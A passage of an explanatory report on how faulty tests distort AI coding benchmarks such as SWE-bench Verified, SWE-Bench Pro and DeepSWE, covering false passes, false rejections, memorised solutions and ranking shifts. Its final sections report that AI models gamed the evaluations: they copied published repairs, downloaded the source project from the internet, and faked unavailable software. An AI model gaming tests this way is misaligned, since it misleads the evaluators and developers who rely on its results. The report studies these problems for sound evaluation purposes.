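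The new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict at first. They required details of the human repair that a correct alternative might lack, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Without those tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%. One of the study's examples is debatable. Twenty-five patches to Django, a web framework, fail a test because they don't convert a numeric password to text, but the issue as the paper summarises it doesn't mention numeric passwords. The 19.8% may therefore include patches that Wang and colleagues would have called undecidable. All these counts cover only how patches behave, whereas the maintainers in METR's study also rejected working patches for being badly written.

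### When false passes change the order

False passes raise every score, but they don't necessarily change a ranking. Let c be the share of tasks that a candidate really solves and m the share of its failures that the tests miss. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × m

If the tests miss 20% of every candidate's failures, candidates that really solve 60% and 20% of the tasks score 68% and 36%. The lead shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the order stays the same. The order can reverse only when the tests miss a larger share of the weaker candidate's failures. For example, if the tests miss 10% of the failures of a candidate that solves 60% of the tasks, and 20% of the failures of one that solves 58%, the two score 64.0% and 66.4%.

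The *SWE-ABS* results for the top five agents show such a difference:

| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Fall (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 15.6 | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 13.0 | 4 → 3 |
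| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 14.6 | 5 → 6 |

If the stronger tests are right, the original ones missed 44% of the leader's failures and 35% of the runner-up's. These five agents started only 2.4 points apart, and their scores fell by amounts that differed by up to 4.6 points, so some were bound to change places. All 30 agents changed places, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was still 0.82, so strong agents mostly stayed near the top.

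The two earlier studies found smaller effects. After *UTBoost*'s corrections, 11 of the 45 entries on SWE-bench Verified changed rank. The top two, Amazon Q Developer and devlo, fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%, because seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's no longer counted as correct. The order of the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied never changed, but the second agent's lead over the third shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 when the researchers discarded every patch that behaved differently from the human repair.

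### How many wrong programs generated inputs catch

People cannot write hundreds of tests for every problem, so benchmark designers increasingly leave the job to language models. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, measured how well this works with a benchmark called TestCase-Eval. It contains 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 200 wrong programs per problem, all by human contestants. A model reads the problem and proposes inputs, without having to state the outputs. The first four columns of figures show the share of wrong programs that at least one input caught:

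| Test writer | 1 input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | One input for a given wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

With 20 inputs, the best model came close to the two experts, who worked on only 20 of the problems. If the tests catch 95.7% of failures, a candidate that really solves 60% of the tasks scores 61.7%. If they catch 80%, as GPT-4.1's tests did, the same candidate scores 68%. These rates were measured on human mistakes, though, and models' mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

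The last column reports a different task, in which the model saw one wrong program and had to write an input that would break it. Experts nearly always succeeded, while the best model failed more than half the time. The models were therefore much better at covering a range of typical mistakes than at working out what was wrong with a particular program. Inefficient programs were especially hard to break. Qwen3-32B broke 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow.

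### When the expected output is wrong

A test needs an expected output as well as an input. If the model must supply both, it has to solve the problem for that input, and a mistake makes the test wrong. Suppose a model writes a test for the `largest` function and states that −5, −2, −9 should give 0. The test then rejects correct programs and passes the faulty one.

Small models often get the expected outputs wrong when they write tests for contest problems. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models write complete tests, with inputs and expected outputs, for 114 problems. They compared the expected outputs with those of three programs that the contest site had accepted, using only inputs on which all three agreed. The 7B model's outputs matched in 28% of cases and the 9B model's in 50%. Each reply could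 contain up to three tests, and at most 5% of replies had every test right.

The usual remedy is to run an accepted program and use its output as the expected one, as EvalPlus does with reference solutions. The model no longer has to work out the output, but it can still write an input that the task forbids. Two correct programs may handle such an input differently, and the one that differs from the reference then fails the test. Liang and colleagues measured this effect by mechanically altering model-written inputs to catch more wrong programs. When they used one accepted program as the standard, the alterations seemed to raise the share caught by about 12 percentage points. After they removed every test on which the other accepted programs disagreed, the gain was about 2 points. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the removed inputs and agreed that the great majority broke the problem's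 rules. EvalPlus alters inputs in a similar way, so its hand-written conditions on valid inputs are essential.

Correct tests can also miss bugs. Tests that check `largest` only on lists of one positive number, for example, miss its bug even when every expected output is right. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on 142 contest problems, asked a 9B Qwen model for five tests per problem. The test inputs could have exposed 24% of the wrong programs if every expected output had been right. The suites exposed 12% because only 29% of the tests were fully correct.

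Further training with a reward for correctness raised the share of correct tests to 47%. But the share of wrong programs that the inputs could have exposed fell to 22%, since a model can be right more often by choosing easier cases. A frontier model would probably compute outputs much more reliably than these small ones, but any training that rewards only correct tests would still favor easier cases.

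### Tests by the candidate or its relatives

Errors are hardest to catch when the test writer shares them. A model that assumes the numbers in a list are positive may write the faulty `largest` function and, for the same reason, never test it on a list of negative numbers. The function would then pass the model's own tests. A judge can similarly repeat its own mistake when it reads a program, but here the mistake is built into the tests.

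Models pass their own tests too easily. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed its own tests up to 40% more often than the real tests. When the model supplied only random inputs and correct programs supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%. Wrong expected outputs therefore seem to inflate pass rates more than poorly chosen inputs do, although the two sets of inputs also differed. On one contest problem, a model that had failed completely still got full marks on its own tests.

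Tests catch even fewer faults when the model writing them has seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept those with the least obvious faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference. The experiment changed when the tests were written but not which model wrote them, so it shows the effect of having the code in the prompt, not of similarity between the models writing the code and the tests.

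*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests written with wrong code in view tended to accept that code, but models seemed less misled by their own wrong code than by code from other sources. This is not what we would expect if tests were more lenient simply because the same model wrote the code.

Neither experiment shows whether a benchmark with tests by one model favours that model over its rivals. *CodeBenchGen* offers a small direct measurement. Its researchers scored GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks, once with GPT-4's tests and once with GPT-3.5's:

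| Tests written by | GPT-4's score | GPT-3.5's score | GPT-4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.3% | 39.7% | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.4% | 38.3% | 3.0 |

Both models scored lower on GPT-3.5's tests than on GPT-4's, but GPT-4 dropped 4.9 points and GPT-3.5 only 1.4. If GPT-4's tests had simply been laxer, missing the same share of both models' failures, GPT-4's lead would have been smaller under its own tests, not larger. The pattern is consistent with self-preference in test writing, and the researchers responded by combining both models' tests.

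The evidence is still thin because it comes from one pair of old models by the same developer, without a margin of error. GPT-4 also led under both test suites, and GPT-3.5's tests may just happen to cover a kind of mistake that GPT-4 makes more often. Outside programming, *Silencer* (2025) found that models score better on mathematics and language benchmarks they wrote themselves, but in those benchmarks the model writes the questions as well as the answers.

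No comparable measurement seems to exist for current models, or for tests that might favour a whole family of models. The question matters more as evaluators use models to strengthen benchmarks. In the *SWE-ABS* study, Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated their procedure on 50 tasks, replacing GPT-5 with GLM-4.7, an open model from another developer. Each model's tests exposed false passes in 31 tasks, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 15.9 points under GLM's tests and 19.4 under GPT-5's. Those averages cannot show whether agents built on OpenAI's models lost less under GPT-5's tests than under GLM's.

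## Whether tests reject correct programs and favour some models

A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails the tests, usually because a test requires something the task description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message. False rejections are harder to prove than false passes. A single input can show that a passing program is wrong, but when a program fails, someone has to compare it with the description to decide whether the program or the test is at fault.

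### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that engineers had vetted for it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the benchmark. False rejections are most likely in tasks that a strong model keeps failing, so the 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit.

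In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too strict about how a model wrote its repair. One of these tasks asks the model to make Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show the types of variables. The developers' own repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, because Python reports an import error before it runs any test in the file.

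Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for unstated requirements. In SymPy, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. According to a bug report, it missed the valid answer 0 when searching for a number whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. That remainder is 0, since 289 is 17 × 17. The developers fixed two other problems in the same change, and their tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

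### Solutions that models remember

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the repair from just a task's ID number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have hinted at them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints.

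These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also wrote that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. But it didn't publish success rates or counts of remembered tasks for each model, so readers can't tell which developer's models gained most.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of contamination in the public results. If models remembered older repairs better, the top ten entries should have solved older tasks more often. The correlation between a task's year and its solve rate was only −0.07, and the margin of error included zero. This is weak evidence against contamination, because all 500 tasks were public years before these models appeared, and a model may have seen the newest tasks as often as the oldest.

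Memorisation and strict tests make each other's effects worse. A model that works out its own repair to Pyreverse will probably fail, while one that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that has 731 public tasks and comes from the data company Scale AI. It retracted the recommendation in a post less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026.

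OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents examined each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

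The faults were of four kinds. Tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour all lead to false rejections. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, leads to false passes. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about this kind, which the engineers saw as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

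Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it, or written an incomplete program that passed weak tests.

OpenAI was criticising a benchmark that ranks its own products, and it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same week. But people with other interests also found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent check of the whole set that classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

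Scale AI itself repaired or removed even more tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the suspicious ones. The engineers corrected the descriptions and left the tests alone. For each correction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a program from the new description, and the researchers kept the correction only if this program passed. The table counts each task once, under its main fault:

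| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct programs |
| Description contradicts tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct programs |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct programs |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Passes wrong programs |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task easier |
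| Other | 15 | 6 | – |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. This is compatible with OpenAI's 30% because about half of the changes concern the grading software, which OpenAI did not list as a separate fault. The unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests add up to 190 tasks, or 26%.

In one task, the program must list the applications on a Mac. The description told models to use the folder's name when an application's own name is unreadable, which gives "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". None of the four model setups that Dan and colleagues ran on this version solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

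On the 642 remaining tasks, eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. The best, Claude Opus 5, failed four tasks. False rejections had apparently caused many of the strongest models' earlier failures, although the more detailed descriptions and the removal of the most troublesome tasks may also have helped.

Both audits relied partly on particular models' failures, so they may have missed false rejections of other models' programs. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks on Verified because o3 had failed them. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and had a judge decide whether each failure was the model's fault. This second check found 39 tasks that reading the tests had missed. It could still have missed a test that rejects only the kind of solution Gemini tends to write.

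### A rival benchmark and its own audits

Datacurve, a startup, published another audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, together with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An LLM judge then decided whether each program solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong programs 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

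The figures fit better as shares of all attempts, although the wording suggests that 24% of correct programs failed. If 8.5% of wrong programs had passed and 24% of correct ones had failed, the overall error rate would lie between those two numbers. VentureBeat gives it as 32%, which is about their sum. If the figures are shares of all attempts, the tests accepted more than 8.5% of wrong programs and rejected more than 24% of correct ones. For example, if half of all attempts passed, then of every 100 programs, 41.5 would be correct and pass, and 24 would be correct and fail. The tests would be rejecting 24 of 65.5 correct programs, or 37%, and accepting 8.5 of 34.5 wrong ones, or 25%.

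Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and it used an LLM judge to decide which programs were correct. Judges often approve wrong programs, and every program that failed the tests but that the judge wrongly approved would have counted as a false rejection. The same judge found very few false rejections on DeepSWE, so it wasn't lenient everywhere, but mistakes may be easier to spot in DeepSWE's tasks.

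Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks with hand-written tests that check a program's behaviour instead of a specific implementation. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran every reference solution against its own tests a few days after the benchmark's release. At first all 113 failed, because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty test, an unstable one or a change in other software since Datacurve built the task. Datacurve's judge could have missed these tasks, since a random sample of 30 has a 29% chance of including none of them.

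Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unstable tests, accounted for some changes in outside software, and graded each program in a fresh environment. The order at the top stayed the same, but lower down Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Datacurve also changed the agents' working environment at the same time, so the test revisions may not have caused these shifts.

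In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far more incorrect programs passing DeepSWE's tests. They had GPT-5.5 examine programs that had passed and write a new test for any requirement a program seemed to break. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a reviewing model judged that the task description required that behaviour. These tests rejected 43.5% of DeepSWE's passing programs, 29.2% of SWE-Bench Pro's and 7.6% of SWE-bench Verified's. False passes made up 20% of all attempts on DeepSWE, compared with the 0.3% Datacurve had found.

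Part of this gap must come from how strictly descriptions are interpreted in each audit. DeepSWE's solutions are over five times as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, which leaves more small requirements to miss. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that reuses tests written for one program on all the others, but the full audit confirmed only half of its rejections. They attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous descriptions. Their method also examines only programs that passed, so it can lower a score but can't restore points lost to a faulty test.

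### LLM judges as auditors of tests

All of these audits except Kim's used language models, although tests were meant to avoid relying on a model's opinion. An audit can hide who wrote each program from the model, or show it no programs at all. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only the description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. They flagged a task as too strict only if both models' answers were no. The models couldn't favour their own programs because they weren't shown any candidate's work.

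Aggarwal and Hu first tried this on 206 tasks with known answers. Claude and GPT together flagged 89% of the tasks that people had found too strict and 4% of those that seemed fine. Claude alone did just as well, while GPT alone flagged 18% of the tasks that seemed fine. These were clear cases, and borderline tasks are probably harder to judge. On the full benchmarks, the two models together flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The 23% is compatible with OpenAI's 16%, since OpenAI examined only part of Verified.

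The 30 best entries on Verified solved flagged tasks 31% of the time on average and other tasks 88% of the time. The judges might simply have flagged difficult tasks, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the programs again with looser tests:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests where the description left a choice open, without seeing any candidate's program.
2. The researchers checked that the new tests still rejected the unrepaired code, and still passed the reference solution and the programs that had passed before.
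3. They reran 2,186 programs that had failed only the tests written for the repair, and 61% now passed.

Looser tests accept more programs even when the original tests were fair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the programs that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the programs the researchers inspected had missed a related case and were correctly rejected by the original tests. The 61% therefore includes some incorrect programs.

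This evidence isn't fully independent, because Claude was one of the judges and also loosened the tests. But readers can run the loosened tests, which makes a wrong verdict easier to find. Datacurve's judge read the candidates' programs and gave an opinion, so self-preference could have affected its verdicts directly. Yao and colleagues' auditor, GPT-5.5, also read the programs, including some it had written, but it had to back every rejection with a test.

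### When test errors change the order

The earlier formula for false passes can be extended to cover false rejections. Let p be the share of tasks that a candidate really solves, f the share of its wrong programs that pass and r the share of its correct programs that fail. Then

observed pass rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (1 − f − r)

Suppose two candidates actually solve 60% and 50% of the tasks. If f is 0.05 and r is 0.20 for both, they score 50% and 42.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the order stays the same, as it always does when both candidates have the same f and r and f + r is less than 1.

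Now suppose that the tests reject 25% of the correct programs from a candidate that is right 60% of the time, and only 10% of those from a candidate that is right 55% of the time. With f still at 0.05, the first scores 47.0% and the second 51.8%, so the weaker candidate leads. A difference of about 6.5 points between their rejection rates would be enough to reverse the order.

Audits that count faulty tasks don't measure these rates. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the *SWE-ABS* study's count of 53 tasks with overly strict new tests isn't the share of correct programs the tests reject. A faulty test can also reject every candidate's program, which lowers all their scores equally. According to the bug report in one task on Verified, the code checker Pylint should follow a standard that puts its data in one folder, but the test requires another. All of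 the top 30 entries failed the test, and all passed once Claude loosened it.

The programs that Aggarwal and Hu reran allow a rough estimate of r for individual models. Four of the top 30 entries used versions of the same simple agent software, mini-SWE-agent, with different models. The last column assumes that the loosened tests are right and that every original pass was deserved:

| Model | Tasks solved, original tests | Failed programs that pass loosened tests | Total | Implied false-rejection rate |
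|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 378 | 45 | 423 | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 372 | 48 | 420 | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 371 | 49 | 420 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 359 | 60 | 419 | 14.3% |

Strict tests seem to have lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than those of the other models. When programs that pass only the loosened tests are also counted, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four models shrinks from 19 tasks to 4. These new pass rates are too high if the loosened tests accept wrong programs, and differences of a few tasks could be due to chance. There is no sign that Claude loosened the tests in favour of Claude models, since GPT-5.2 gained the most.

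Across the top 30, the same correction adds between 33 and 60 tasks per entry and changes the rank of 28 entries. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper limit on the credit that strict tests withhold. The corrected order isn't reliable either, because it leaves the false passes in place. The next table shows the five agents whose scores fell under the stronger tests by Yu, Cao and colleagues, along with their scores under the loosened ones:

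| Agent | Original score | Loosened tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 87.8% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 86.0% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 84.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 83.8% | 61.8% |

Atlassian's agent comes second of the five under the loosened tests and last under the stronger ones. Perhaps it tends to repair what the bug report describes and little else, so its fixes would pass lenient tests but fail thorough ones. Nobody seems to have made both corrections on the same programs, so the true order of these agents is unknown.

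Chance alone would make it hard to establish that tests favour some models. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries in the top 30 by looking only at tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. A typical pair had about 60 such tasks, and the higher-ranked agent solved just one more of them than its neighbour. None of the 29 pairs differed by more than chance could explain, though agents further apart in the ranking often did.

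Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and scores models on only 484 of the 500 tasks, those that work on Epoch's computers. The 16 omitted tasks outnumber the difference in tasks solved between most neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

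### Unequal memory and unequal cheating

Memory could make test errors favour particular models, because a model that remembers a hidden requirement has a lower false-rejection rate than an equally good one that doesn't. This could matter, since OpenAI's 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6% of the benchmark. But GPT-5.2, which solved them, had the highest false-rejection rate of the four models in the table. Remembering some requirements evidently didn't give it an advantage over the other three, which may have remembered as many or more.

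There is better evidence that models differ in how often they cheat, for example by copying a published repair instead of working one out. Datacurve's judge found such copying in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed from each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 1% of those from Gemini models, and none from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Copied solutions made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

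A copied solution may pass every test because it is correct, but the model hasn't shown that it can solve the task, so copying raises f in the formula. Suppose two candidates can solve 60% and 55% of the tasks, and both have a false-rejection rate of 0.10 and an f of 0.05. If copying raises the second candidate's f to 0.15, the first scores 56.0% and the second 56.3%.

Subtracting every copied pass would overcorrect. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks. When they blocked its access to the source, it still solved 237 of them, so about a third of those passes had depended on copying. If the same share applied to Opus 4.7, copying on 12% of attempts would have added about 4 points to its score.

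Newer models still try such shortcuts. When Dan and colleagues allowed internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project that the task came from. This count covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether others tried this less often. Without internet access, Opus 5, Gemini and the open model Inkling each faked outside software that they could not download in at least one task. For their main results, the researchers removed the published fixes from the agents' environment, blocked internet access and graded every program on a clean copy of the code. These steps blocked the ways they knew of to copy a solution during a test, but models could still use solutions they had memorised in training.
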